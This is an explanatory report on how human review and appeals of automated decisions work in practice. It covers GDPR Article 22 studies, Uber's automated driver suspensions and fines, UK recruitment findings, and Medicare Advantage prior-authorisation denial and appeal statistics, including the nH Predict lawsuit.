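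Explanations made the information Kim received seem fairer, and a right to contest made the procedure seem fairer. After allowing for the other factors, explanations accounted for 22% of the variation in the first set of ratings, and the right to contest accounted for 14% in the second. Human oversight of the original decision made no detectable difference, and the data were about seven times more likely if oversight had no effect than if it had one. Further analysis suggested that oversight slightly lowered people's confidence that the process was consistent and unbiased.

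Participants gave the bank credit for letting Kim challenge a decision afterwards, but not for involving a human beforehand. Under Article 22, however, meaningful human involvement before a decision removes the right to contest it.

The right to contest had a smaller effect on whether participants thought Kim had a voice. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average rating rose from −1.84 without the right to −0.81 or −0.65 with it, depending on the version. Participants recognised that the bank could correct a mistake, but doubted that Kim would be heard or could influence the result. They may have been right to doubt this, since they knew only that Kim could appeal, not how often appeals succeeded.

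A later study by the same team, *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025), asked 223 people about a city that used either a fully automated system or a human and an AI together to find illegal holiday rentals. Participants considered the human and AI together more able and more benevolent than the automated system. Those who thought the decision-maker able and honest also tended to call the process fair, so involving a human may make the process seem fairer by making the decision-maker seem more able.

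The difference may lie in what the human does. In Kim's study, a person at the bank looked only at decisions the system was uncertain about. In an older study that Yurrita and colleagues discuss, people found a process fairer when a human made the decision with the system's advice, though mainly for simple tasks. But all of these participants were judging a description, so their ratings could not reflect how well the human at the bank or the city did the job.

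### A field experiment with real appeals

One experiment, *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023), did follow appeals that people cared about. The researchers worked with the volunteer moderators of r/pics, a picture-sharing community on Reddit with more than 29 million members. Over four months, 880 people appealed against being banned. The researchers randomly assigned 438 of them to the usual process, in which a message went straight to the moderators. The other 442 first had to complete a form that asked what they had done and why, what they would do differently, which rule they had broken, and which of five sample comments the community should allow. Moderators saw their appeals only once the form was complete.

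Only 131 of the 442 completed it, although it took a typical user less than five minutes. Moderators still granted 42 appeals in this group, compared with 48 in the other. The form therefore removed 70% of the appeals from their queue, but apparently few of the successful ones. Moderators also responded to 80% of the appeals they saw, up from 60%, and one said that users' answers on the form gave context they could not get elsewhere.

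The form's success is uncertain because so few appeals were granted. The results are consistent with the form having raised the success rate by about 2.5 percentage points or lowered it by about 5.5, and a drop that large would mean losing half of all successful appeals. Atreja and colleagues describe the people who gave up as insincere or abusive, but software had classed only 57 of the 442 opening messages as toxic, and about two-thirds of the people who wrote politely also gave up. The researchers acknowledge that some who gave up may have struggled with a form in English. People whose first message was rated as promising were more likely to finish, but the ratings were based on moderators' past decisions, which may have favoured articulate people.

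The results also give a real example of a reversal rate that depends on who appeals. Banned users were randomly assigned to the usual process or a process with a form, so the two groups' bans should have been equally justified. Yet moderators granted 11% of the appeals they saw under the usual process and 32% of those that came with a form.

Nobody checked whether the granted appeals deserved to succeed. For many bans, an appeal could deserve to succeed even if the ban had not been a mistake. The moderators wanted to know whether users understood the rules and would behave better, and one said that a promise to follow the guidelines was enough to lift a ban. Lifting a ban for that reason is closer to forgiving the user than to correcting an error. Human moderators had also imposed the bans, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about whether reviewers defer to a machine.

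### The experiment that is missing

*AppealMod* has limits, but it comes closer than the other experiments to the situation Article 22 describes, in which a reviewer reopens a decided case with new evidence from the person affected.

| Study | Participant's position | New evidence from the affected person | Did the researchers know the right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaudeul and colleagues | Adviser's client, before a decision | None | Yes, from applicants' performance |
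| *No Thoughts Just AI* | The same | None | Only in part; four candidates were equally good |
| *Stuck on Suggestions* | The same | None | Yes |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Person appealing | Written appeals that could not succeed | No |
| Yurrita and colleagues, on Kim's loan | Observer of a refusal | None | No |
| Atreja and colleagues | Reviewer of a human's decision | Answers to a form | No |

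The results on automation bias can't be applied directly to human review, because the reviewer's position differs in ways that could help or hurt. The officer reviewing the returning applicant's refusal knows that she disputes it, which gives him a reason to doubt it. He also has her foreign statements, and the Allegheny case suggests that outside information helps people notice a machine's mistakes. But the refusal is already the bank's official decision, so reversing it means telling colleagues that they were wrong. If most of the appeals he sees are hopeless, he may also stop expecting to find a good one.

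A bank and a research team could measure these effects with old loans. They would collect the files of borrowers who had repaid and of others who had defaulted, and tell experienced officers that the system had refused all of these borrowers. Some officers would see only the original file, and others would also see evidence from the borrower that the system had not used. Half of each group would see the system's score. Because the researchers would know who had repaid, they could measure the share of wrong refusals that officers overturned and the share of correct refusals that they overturned. To detect an increase from 60% to 75% in the share of wrong refusals overturned, they would need about 150 wrongly refused files for each of the two groups they compared, which is manageable.

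The design would have weaknesses. Past borrowers had all passed some earlier test, so they would differ from people the bank actually refused, and officers might take more care in a study than on a busy workday. But the design would separate the effect of the new evidence from the effect of the machine's score, which no experiment described here does.

There is even less evidence on system change. None of these experiments gave the results of reviews to the people who maintained a system and then tested whether its next version made fewer mistakes. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend using overseers' feedback to improve the AI, but their participants could not give any. The closest result comes from users who made a text classifier less biased, but they inspected the model itself, whereas a loan officer sees one disputed case at a time. A fair test would give one credit-scoring team its loan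 officers' reasons for each reversal, give another team only the number of reversals, and compare the two revised systems on new applicants, including people who would never have appealed.

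## What regulators and courts have found

The fullest survey of how regulators and courts first applied the GDPR to automated decisions is *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR*, published in May 2022 by the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank. Its researchers found more than 70 public documents from 18 European countries, the UK and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions. They used press releases, annual reports and news stories to fill in the facts. Nineteen of the documents were court rulings, and the rest included enforcement decisions, opinions and general guidance. The review therefore covers fewer than 70 disputes, and it doesn't give a success rate.

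Most of the disputes came from a few areas. ComplexDiscovery's *Serving Mankind?*, which reprints the review's opening chapter, describes groups of cases about students, gig workers, credit scores, and governments' checks on benefits and tax. People often won without relying on Article 22. For instance, regulators and courts held that schools in France and Sweden acted unlawfully when they used facial recognition to control entry or record attendance, because the schools had no valid legal ground and the use was disproportionate. They didn't consider whether Article 22 applied. Cases on these grounds are easier for complainants, who don't have to prove that no human took part in a decision or that its effects were significant.

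Organisations sometimes won too. In Austria, a public body's automated assessment of jobseekers' chances of finding work was lawful because it served the body's public tasks, according to the slides *ADM Case Law under the GDPR* (Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna, 2022).

When regulators found an automated process unlawful, they almost always did more than impose a fine. They ordered the organisation to stop the practice, delete the data or stop collecting it. Stopping a practice is a system change, and it protects people who never complained. But none of these orders resembles the second look at one decision that the returning applicant wants from her bank. The review is therefore much better evidence of how regulators treat automated systems than of what happens when someone asks for human review.

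Two Italian cases came closest to connecting the safeguards with maintaining a system. The regulator faulted the delivery companies Deliveroo and Foodinho for not checking that their decisions about riders were accurate. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna use the cases to illustrate the "suitable measures" that Article 22 requires beyond its three named rights. On this reading, the article already requires a controller to check how well its system works.

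Article 22 has featured in more disputes since then, the largest by far concerning Uber. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) lists several. In August 2026, for example, a Berlin court upheld a regulator's order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes.

### The fine for Uber's automatic suspensions

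In 2020 the French human rights organisation Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained about Uber to the CNIL, France's data protection regulator, on behalf of 171 drivers. It added to the complaint in 2021. Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, so the Dutch data protection authority led the investigation, with the CNIL's help.

On 21 August 2026, the Dutch authority announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, reports the findings in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers who were flagged for suspected fraud or whose customer ratings were too low, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while blocked. The authority found that Uber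 had breached the prohibition in Article 22 and had told drivers too little about its automated decisions. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) refers to a "complete absence of human intervention".

One sign of fraud was an unnecessary detour, which a driver might take to inflate the fare. But a driver might also leave the usual route because of a closed road or at a passenger's request. The published summaries do not include the number of suspended drivers who had cheated. The authority did not need that number, because an automated suspension can breach Article 22 even if the driver is guilty. The case therefore provides evidence about Uber's procedure, but little about how often its software was wrong.

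Uber disputes the findings and the size of the fine. It said suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent removals, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber also said it removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure would weaken any claim that permanent removals were common, but it covers one year and excludes temporary suspensions. The authority has not published its own count of the drivers affected.

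The fine doesn't indicate that number either, because the authority calculated it as a fraction of Uber's turnover. Uber's worldwide turnover was about €44.5 billion in 2025, so the GDPR's maximum fine, 4% of turnover, was about €1.78 billion. Uber's fine is a little under half of that.

Uber has appealed, and the EDPB noted in October 2026 that there was no final court decision. According to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land, courts had annulled, or companies were still challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines that regulators had announced.

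### Why Uber stopped

According to the EDPB, Uber has stopped the violations. The fine cannot have been the reason, because the conduct it punished ended in 2022, four years earlier. The same complaint also led to a €10 million fine in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers and a €290 million fine in July 2024 for sending their data to the United States, but those also came after that conduct had ended.

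Pressure from the complaint and from drivers' lawsuits in Amsterdam is a more plausible cause, because both were under way while Uber still used the automatic suspensions, but timing is the only evidence for this. Uber may have had commercial reasons, such as losing good drivers to false alarms. Its statement to ABC News, in *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), refers to "historic policies that were discontinued years ago" but gives no reason for ending them. Successful reviews of individual suspensions could also have persuaded Uber's staff that the software was unreliable, but the regulators' summaries don't mention any such reviews.

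A suspended driver could see that he had lost his account, but he could not show that nobody at Uber had looked at his case. The practice came to light after the Swiss digital rights group PersonalData.io helped the French drivers seek data about the decisions, the Ligue combined their complaints, and a regulator with investigative powers examined the process. Individual requests for review would not have brought this information together unless Uber had chosen to collect it.

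The change may have been modest. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, reports that Uber says its current policies include human review and that it no longer removes drivers permanently through automated systems alone. The GDPR does not forbid companies from scoring or removing drivers, so Uber could comply by having an employee check each case while its software kept flagging the same detours. That would still be a system change, because it would alter the process for every driver, including those who never complain. But a driver who took a detour around a closed road would depend on the employee to notice the closure.

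The fine also does not compensate anyone. PersonalData.io told Sterling that it was preparing a class action for damages. Stichting WIE International, a Dutch foundation, has brought a broader claim about how Uber sets drivers' pay and decides who is offered each ride. In an extract from its summons, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, the foundation argues that both practices breach Article 22. It wants Uber to stop them, destroy the driver data used to train its models, and pay damages. Uber could hardly meet these demands by having an employee approve every ride, so a win for the foundation might force it to change the algorithms themselves.

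Consultants working for the foundation estimated that 48% of the drivers in a Dutch dataset ended up earning less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. These figures are preliminary and come from one side of a lawsuit, but they show why the claim is collective, since a driver who knows only his own earnings cannot tell whether an algorithm reduced them or he had a bad year.

### When human involvement is only symbolic

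In the Dutch authority's case, no human had taken part in the suspensions. Four drivers who sued Uber in Amsterdam faced a harder problem, because the company said that people had decided to close their accounts. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, software flagged possible fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of Uber's risk team then had to consider other facts before confirming or rejecting each flag. Uber told all four drivers that they had committed fraud and that its decision was final. It gave three of them no details of the alleged fraud.

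A lower court accepted Uber's account in March 2021. It concluded that the decisions were not fully automated and that the drivers therefore had no right to information about the algorithm (EU Law Analysis, 2021). On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in three of the four cases.

The appeal judges found that Uber had failed to show what its employees contributed, but did not say that two employees could never contribute meaningfully to such a decision. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, says that the risk team worked in Kraków and had no personal contact with these drivers. The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a suspended driver and used the conversation to decide whether to remove him, and no evidence that the team's work was "much more than a purely symbolic act".

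This gives companies a reason to keep records that could also help them improve their systems. Suppose Uber had shown that its risk team cleared 150 of every 1,000 drivers flagged by the software, and had recorded the reasons in each case. The court would have had good evidence of real human involvement, and Uber's engineers could have studied the 150 false alarms. A written policy requiring employees to consider all the facts is much weaker evidence because it does not show that they do.

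The remaining driver lost because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, which the court considered enough to make human involvement plausible. An interview is surely better than a message announcing a final decision, but because of it the driver could not claim an explanation of the software's part in the decision. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch commentary on the rulings, criticises this result. An algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person makes the final decision, and the person affected has just as much reason to want an explanation. Austria's regulator had taken the broader view in 2020 and granted an explanation of a process that was not fully automated. The SCHUFA ruling later reduced the problem for people whose cases depend heavily on a score.

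On the same day in April 2023, the court also ruled on Ola, another ride-hailing company. In 2021, a lower court had already ordered Ola to explain a fully automated decision. Commentators on EU Law Analysis called this the first order of its kind and said they had expected the GDPR's rules on automated decisions to have no practical effect. The drivers who appealed against Uber and Ola wanted to know how the companies matched them with passengers, set fares and calculated the probability that a driver was committing fraud. Metikoš reports that the court granted most of their requests. The companies had to disclose the factors they considered and their overall weight, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons for a decision. Trade secrets might justify withholding some details, but not all of them.

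A driver who won one of these appeals got better information, but would still have to use it to get his account back. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports that in April 2021 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to restore the accounts of another group of drivers within a week. This was individual correction, because the order covered only the drivers who had sued and not others whom the same software had flagged.

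After the appeal rulings, Uber told TaxiPoint, a news site for the taxi trade, that the rulings concerned only "a few specific drivers from the UK" and very specific circumstances. The company also maintained that humans had made the decisions. Uber may have been right about the rulings' legal reach, but a repeat player, in Galanter's account, would also want people to see a defeat as concerning a few accounts, with no implications for the wider system. Even the drivers who had won were not guaranteed their information. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* records a further ruling in October 2023 that Uber had failed to comply.

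### Employers that may not know they automate decisions

Many British employers may be making automated recruitment decisions without realising it. For *Recruitment rewired* (2026), the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 about how they used automation to recruit staff. It concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions about candidates, and that the law required more safeguards than they seemed to have in place.

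An employer can easily overlook solely automated rejections when a person makes the final hiring decision. Suppose 500 people apply for a job. Software rejects the 300 with the lowest scores, and a recruiter carefully reads the other 200 applications. A person chose who got the job, but nobody looked at the 300, so their rejections were solely automated. The ICO therefore tells employers that involve humans to do so consistently for every candidate at a given stage.

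If an employer believes that a human makes all its decisions, it has no reason to tell the 300 that they can ask for a human review. They won't ask, so individual decisions won't be corrected, and the employer will take the silence as a sign that its process works and won't change it.

The ICO's evidence is limited because the employers volunteered, and the regulator stresses that it did not audit or investigate them. It also gives no figure for "many". Employers that agree to talk to a regulator may be more careful than most, in which case the problem is probably worse elsewhere. But those that use automation heavily may have had more reason to take part.

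In surveys, most organisations report human oversight of their AI. The ICO's impact assessment cites government research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs and only 2% reported no oversight. In financial services, 55% of AI applications involved automated decision-making in 2024, but firms regarded only 2% of those as fully autonomous. But these answers are compatible with the ICO's findings about recruitment. The employer with 500 applicants could truthfully say that it checks its software's output, even though it checks only the candidates the software favours.

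People's fears do not quite match these risks either. Most UK adults worry about computers making important decisions without human input, but the ICO's research on recruitment found them generally comfortable with software that filters CVs. They were warier of online behavioural assessments. They thought automation could remove old biases but feared it could also introduce new ones, and they said they understood little about how the systems work. A candidate who takes an online personality test at least knows that a machine is assessing her, but a CV filter is much harder to notice. People may therefore be less able to challenge the filter, even though it worries them less.

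Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch authority that fined Uber, says in its *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026) that both employers and applicants are using much more AI in recruitment.

### Requests that nobody counts

There appears to be no published count of requests for human review under Article 22. People send these requests to the controller, which has no duty under the article to report them.

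Regulators count complaints, but these counts don't show how often people ask for human review. According to the law firm Linklaters, the Dutch authority received more than 13,500 complaints and tips about possible GDPR breaches in 2025, over 75% more than in 2024. Most of the complaints concerned people's attempts to use their rights, especially the rights to see their data and have it erased. A bank might draw no complaints because it promptly reviewed thousands of refusals when customers asked, or because it hid its appeal form and received no requests.

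*The right of access in automated decision-making* (Custers and Heijne, 2022) is the most systematic study of how a related right works in practice. It surveyed data protection authorities in 30 European countries, 21 of which replied, and interviewed experts from privacy organisations. The respondents thought that controllers should give people most kinds of information about the logic and consequences of automated decisions, but reported that controllers rarely or never provided most of it, often citing trade secrets. The study relied on what regulators and campaigners had observed, so it may have missed controllers that answered requests without a dispute. If its findings are broadly right, many people lacked the information they needed to prepare a good case for a reviewer.

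Without a count of requests, published cases are a poor guide to how the right usually works. They can't show whether individual correction is common, because successful corrections rarely enter enforcement records. In the loan example, 20 refused applicants asked the bank for a review and ten got their loans. Those ten have no reason to contact a regulator. If one of the other ten does, the regulator's file will record the bank's refusal but not the ten loans it granted after review.

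Several other obstacles can keep a bad decision from becoming a published case. The person has to know about the right, and PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide* (2026) reports that nearly two in five people in the Netherlands did not know they could ask for a human. The person also usually needs help from an organisation with money and expertise, such as the union that supported the Amsterdam drivers. The regulator then has to pursue the matter, and only 0.03% of Dutch cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. As a result, published cases tend to involve large companies and workers who are in touch with one another, and are much less likely to involve someone refused by a small lender.

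Misfit cases are especially likely to be missing from enforcement files, even if they were common. A bank that hears the returning applicant out and still applies its domestic-records rule has given her every safeguard in Article 22, so a regulator might find no breach.

Regulators could learn more by choosing which organisations to examine instead of waiting for complaints. The EDPB plans an enforcement action on recruitment for 2027. If the authorities picked some employers at random, they could ask each one how many rejected candidates had requested a human review, how many had succeeded, and whether the employer had changed its software as a result.

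## Appeal statistics from health insurance and online platforms

Controllers don't have to publish how many people ask for human review under Article 22, but American health insurers must report how many treatments they refuse to cover, how often people appeal and how many appeals succeed. Some online platforms publish similar counts. These figures cover millions of decisions, including ordinary ones that never reach a regulator or a court. But many of the decisions are not solely automated, and the totals don't separate doctors' refusals from automated ones. The figures therefore show how appeals work at scale but are only indirect evidence of how Article 22 works.

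### Asking an insurer before treatment

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. More than half of its members have chosen Medicare Advantage, in which a private insurer provides the coverage. The government pays the insurer a fixed amount per member, so the insurer can raise its profits by refusing to pay for care.

Insurers control costs partly through *prior authorisation*, which means they pay for certain treatments only if the doctor gets their approval first. Almost all Medicare Advantage members (99%) need it for some services, usually expensive ones such as chemotherapy or a hospital stay, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, an American health policy research organisation. The report's count of denials includes partial ones,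 such as when an insurer approves ten of 14 therapy sessions.

Appeals should work at least as well in health insurance as anywhere else. A patient or her doctor can appeal to the insurer, and if the insurer upholds its denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. The doctor knows the insurer's rules, holds the medical records and often wants the treatment to go ahead. Article 22 gives a refused borrower neither an outside reviewer nor expert help.

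In 2024, insurers decided 52.8 million requests and denied 4.1 million of them, or 7.7%. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials (roughly 470,000), and 80.7% of those appeals (roughly 380,000) succeeded at least in part.

On appeal, insurers reversed about 9.3% of all their denials (0.115 × 0.807) and upheld another 2.2%. If the reviewers were always right, the bounds derived earlier imply that the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9.3% to 97.8%, because nobody challenged the other 3.6 million.

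KFF points out that a successful appeal may mean the insurer should have approved the request at once, or only that the doctor had left out a document. In the second case, the patient needed the treatment and a fully informed reviewer would have approved it, but the insurer's rules may not need to change.

Appeal rates also vary greatly between insurers. At Kaiser, people appealed 1.6% of denials and won 51% of the time, so the company reversed fewer than one denial in a hundred. At CVS, people appealed 19.9% of denials. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated group of doctors, who may settle many disagreements before anyone files an appeal. Its low appeal rate could also mean that its members find it harder to appeal, and the totals are consistent with both explanations.

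### A random check of denials

A random audit could narrow this wide range, and the federal health department's inspector general has done something close to one. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (HHS OIG, 2022) used a random sample of 250 prior authorisation denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. Investigators removed ineligible cases, then experts in Medicare's rules reviewed the rest, and doctors examined the cases that depended on medical need. They estimated that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules, so traditional Medicare, which the government runs, would probably have paid.

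Within three months, insurers had reversed about three of every 13 of these wrong denials, mostly after appeals. The reversed cases made up 3% of all denials.

In the sample, insurers reversed every wrong denial that somebody appealed. Their reviewers therefore recognised the mistakes that reached them, and the main problem was that few did. There were few appeals, so the true success rate may be below 100%, but the pattern suggests that more appeals, or audits that needed no appeal, would have helped more than better reviewers.

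The 13% is an incomplete error rate, because the investigators relied on records from the insurers. If a doctor never sent a crucial scan, the denial might have looked correct to the investigators even though the patient needed the treatment. Judging by KFF's figures, such cases may be common. In 2019, people appealed 7.5% of denials and won more than 80% of the time, so insurers reversed at least 6% of denials, twice the 3% that the investigators classed as both wrong and reversed. The other reversals may include appeals with new documents and cases that the insurer conceded. The comparison is rough, since the 3% is based on a handful of cases and the two sources cover different insurers and periods.

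Many of the wrong denials came from insurers' own rules. One insurer refused a walker, estimated to cost $112, to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient already had a cane and the insurer allowed only one cane or walker every five years. The investigators' doctors found that the patient could not walk safely with only a cane. Another insurer refused a follow-up scan of a growth on an adrenal gland because the growth measured less than two centimetres, although the doctors wanted to know whether it was cancer. That patient got the scan after an appeal, but the insurer would have to change its size limit to prevent the same denial for other patients.

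Both denials resemble misfit cases, but Medicare's coverage rules contained no such limits. A reviewer could therefore rule for these patients without inventing an exception, unlike in the case of the applicant with foreign bank records.

At HHS OIG's request, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, agreed to clarify when insurers may add their own criteria. For coverage from 2024 onwards, a rule forbids insurers from using prior authorisation to make coverage more restrictive than traditional Medicare's. Such a rule can protect patients who never appeal, but insurers denied a larger share of requests in 2024 than in 2023, so the totals don't show its effect.

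### Care after a hospital stay

The totals also don't show the large differences between treatments. In June 2026, the inspector general published two reports on post-acute care, which patients receive after leaving hospital. They used June 2024 data for 19 insurers with 29.3 million members, about 86% of Medicare Advantage enrolment, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95 Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026).

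HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers skilled nursing facilities, where patients get short-term nursing and therapy. Its companion report, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, covers inpatient rehabilitation, which includes intensive therapy after a stroke, and long-term care hospitals for patients with several serious conditions. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) compiles the denial and appeal rates. The last two columns below are calculated from those rates, assuming reviewers were always right.

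| Care requested | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Lowest share of denials that were wrong | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All services, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17.1% | 99.1% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13.3% | 82.3% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13.0% | 77.0% |

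About 8.4% of requests for long-term hospital care ended in a denial that the insurer later reversed, compared with 2.1% of requests for nursing facility care. Patients who requested long-term hospital care were thus four times as likely to have to fight for an approval that the insurer eventually gave. Denials of nursing facility care had a much higher reversal rate, but insurers denied long-term hospital care far more often.

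There were enough appeals to show that the difference in reversal rates is real. Healthcare Brew's *Medicare Advantage organizations denying long term rehab care at high rates* reports that 272 of 754 appeals for long-term hospitals succeeded, as did 1,406 of 3,295 for rehabilitation. But HealthDay's *UnitedHealth, Humana and CVS Denied Post Hospital Care* reports that investigators could not tell from the data alone how many denials were inappropriate.

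The inspector general takes the 95% reversal rate as a sign that insurers refused some patients care they needed, and is concerned about the denials that nobody appealed. KFF adds that insurers may reverse denials to protect their government quality ratings, which fall when they lose an appeal before the independent reviewer. An insurer that expects few appeals may therefore prefer to concede them, much as Galanter's repeat players settle cases they might lose.

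That motive cannot be the whole explanation, because insurers upheld nearly two-thirds of the appealed denials of long-term hospital care, which also go to an independent reviewer. Money may account for some of the difference. Traditional Medicare paid an average of $43,000 for a stay in a long-term hospital in 2023 and $16,000 for one in a nursing facility, so conceding a nursing facility appeal costs less. The nursing facility denials may also have been less justified.

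Winning an appeal did not undo the harm of the initial denial. Such denials delayed post-acute care by five or six days on average, and many patients wait in a hospital bed, where they risk infections and falls and may owe a daily charge.

The inspector general also found that insurers and their contractors denied nursing facility care to 40% of the nursing home residents who requested it, compared with 11% of other members, a pattern that no single patient could have seen. The gap doesn't prove unfair treatment, because residents may differ medically from other patients. HHS OIG recommended that CMS find out the reasons for it. Investigators could make the comparison because they had obtained a record of each request. CMS normally collects only totals, so HHS OIG also asked it to collect request-level data regularly. CMS did not explicitly accept or reject the recommendations. Those in the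 companion report remain open, with an update due on 7 December 2026.

### The part that algorithms play

Insurers use software to approve simple requests, find relevant passages in medical files and predict how much care a patient will need. Their clinical staff review the requests, but the published rates do not show how much the software influences staff decisions.

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, draws on more than 280,000 pages of internal documents from the three largest insurers. UnitedHealthcare denied 8.7% of requests for post-acute care in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022. Its denial rate for all services rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%, so the change was not visible in the published totals.

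UnitedHealthcare was introducing automation during the same years. In 2021 it tested a model that approved some requests automatically and set others aside for staff. According to the minutes of an internal committee, the tests led to faster reviews and more denials, because reviewers found evidence against approval that the original review had missed. Clinicians using the model issued the denials. The minutes give only the company's own explanation for the increase, so they don't establish how many of the extra denials were right, or whether the clinicians became more accurate or merely stricter.

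The timing suggests that automation contributed to the rise in denials but doesn't establish it. In 2021 UnitedHealthcare also decided to move its post-acute care to naviHealth, a firm its parent group had bought the year before. In 2022, the first full year of that arrangement, it denied 12.6% of requests for nursing facilities, up from 1.4% in 2019. The subcommittee's staff acknowledge that the figures are troubling whether software or human discretion produced them.

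The contractor naviHealth handled half of the nursing facility requests in the inspector general's review. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% when insurers made the decision and 9% at other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that people appealed. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of all its appealed nursing facility denials, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

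In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group met to explore whether machine learning could predict which denials of post-acute care people would appeal and which appeals would succeed. An insurer that wanted fewer wrong denials could use such a model to approve requests whose denials would probably be overturned. If it only wanted fewer successful appeals, it could use the model to be careful only with patients likely to appeal, which would lower its reversal rate but leave everyone else's denials in place.

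Patients appeal only against denials, but insurers have their own reasons to look for wrongful approvals. The subcommittee found that CVS tested a model meant to maximise approvals and concluded that it approved too many requests the company thought should be denied. CVS also dropped a plan to reduce the overall volume of prior authorisation because the company would have lost too much in savings.

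### The lawsuit over nH Predict

The best-known dispute about these tools concerns nH Predict, a naviHealth program that estimates how long a patient will need care by comparing them with similar past patients. A document in the Senate report appears to show that nH Predict projected 16.6 days for a patient who entered a nursing facility in June 2019. The patient's lawyer says naviHealth ended coverage on the 17th day.

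In November 2023, the family of Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter (2026), a critic of the industry, writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and that Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

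The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict to deny care, although its plan documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The company denies this. *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* reports that a spokesperson for Optum, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, told Becker's that the tool helps staff tell families and caregivers what help a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow CMS's criteria and the member's plan.

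No court has yet decided which account is right. In the *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026), a magistrate judge wrote that the parties could argue later about whether nH Predict decides coverage. An earlier ruling dismissed several claims that conflicted with federal law but let the plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts and its duty of good faith.

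The March 2026 order requires UnitedHealth to produce documents on how the tool works, whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions, how an internal board supervised it and how managers evaluated the staff who made care recommendations. The company does not have to hand over the source code or the underlying data. The evidence about staff could be decisive, because Potter reports that naviHealth set a target in 2023 to keep patients' stays within 1% of the projected days, and that employees who missed it risked discipline. If that is correct, a person may have signed each denial with little freedom to disagree with the tool, which is the problem the Amsterdam judges saw in Uber's risk team.

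After the plaintiffs had waited more than two years, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave them until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent other patients. Under the order, the case should be ready for trial in December 2027.

The 90% error rate that reports about the case often attribute to nH Predict is an allegation. Potter explains that it comes from the share of challenged denials that were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Taken at face value, these two figures are compatible with any error rate between 0.18% and 99.98%. They would be good evidence that patients who appeal tend to win, but almost no evidence about the 99.8% who did not appeal.

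The inspector general's 97% does not measure nH Predict. It concerns naviHealth's work as a contractor on requests for admission, whereas the lawsuit centres on when coverage should end, and UnitedHealthcare told the Senate subcommittee that nH Predict did not decide admissions. Figures from Acentra, an outside organisation that reviews such endings of coverage for Medicare and has no rating of its own to protect, are more relevant. It sided with the patient in 48% of appeals from Medicare Advantage members whose insurer was ending their nursing facility coverage, according to American College of Physician Advisors' *News to Note* (2026). These appeals involved many insurers and whatever tools they used, so they don't measure nH Predict either.

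### Whether years of reversals reduced denials

If insurers learned from successful appeals, they should gradually issue fewer denials, or at least lose a smaller share of appeals. KFF's yearly figures show neither trend. The 2019 denial rate and the 2022 appeal rate come from *Medicare Advantage Prior Authorizations Surge Amid New CMS Rules and Legislative Reforms*, a summary of KFF's earlier work by the company Sunknowledge.

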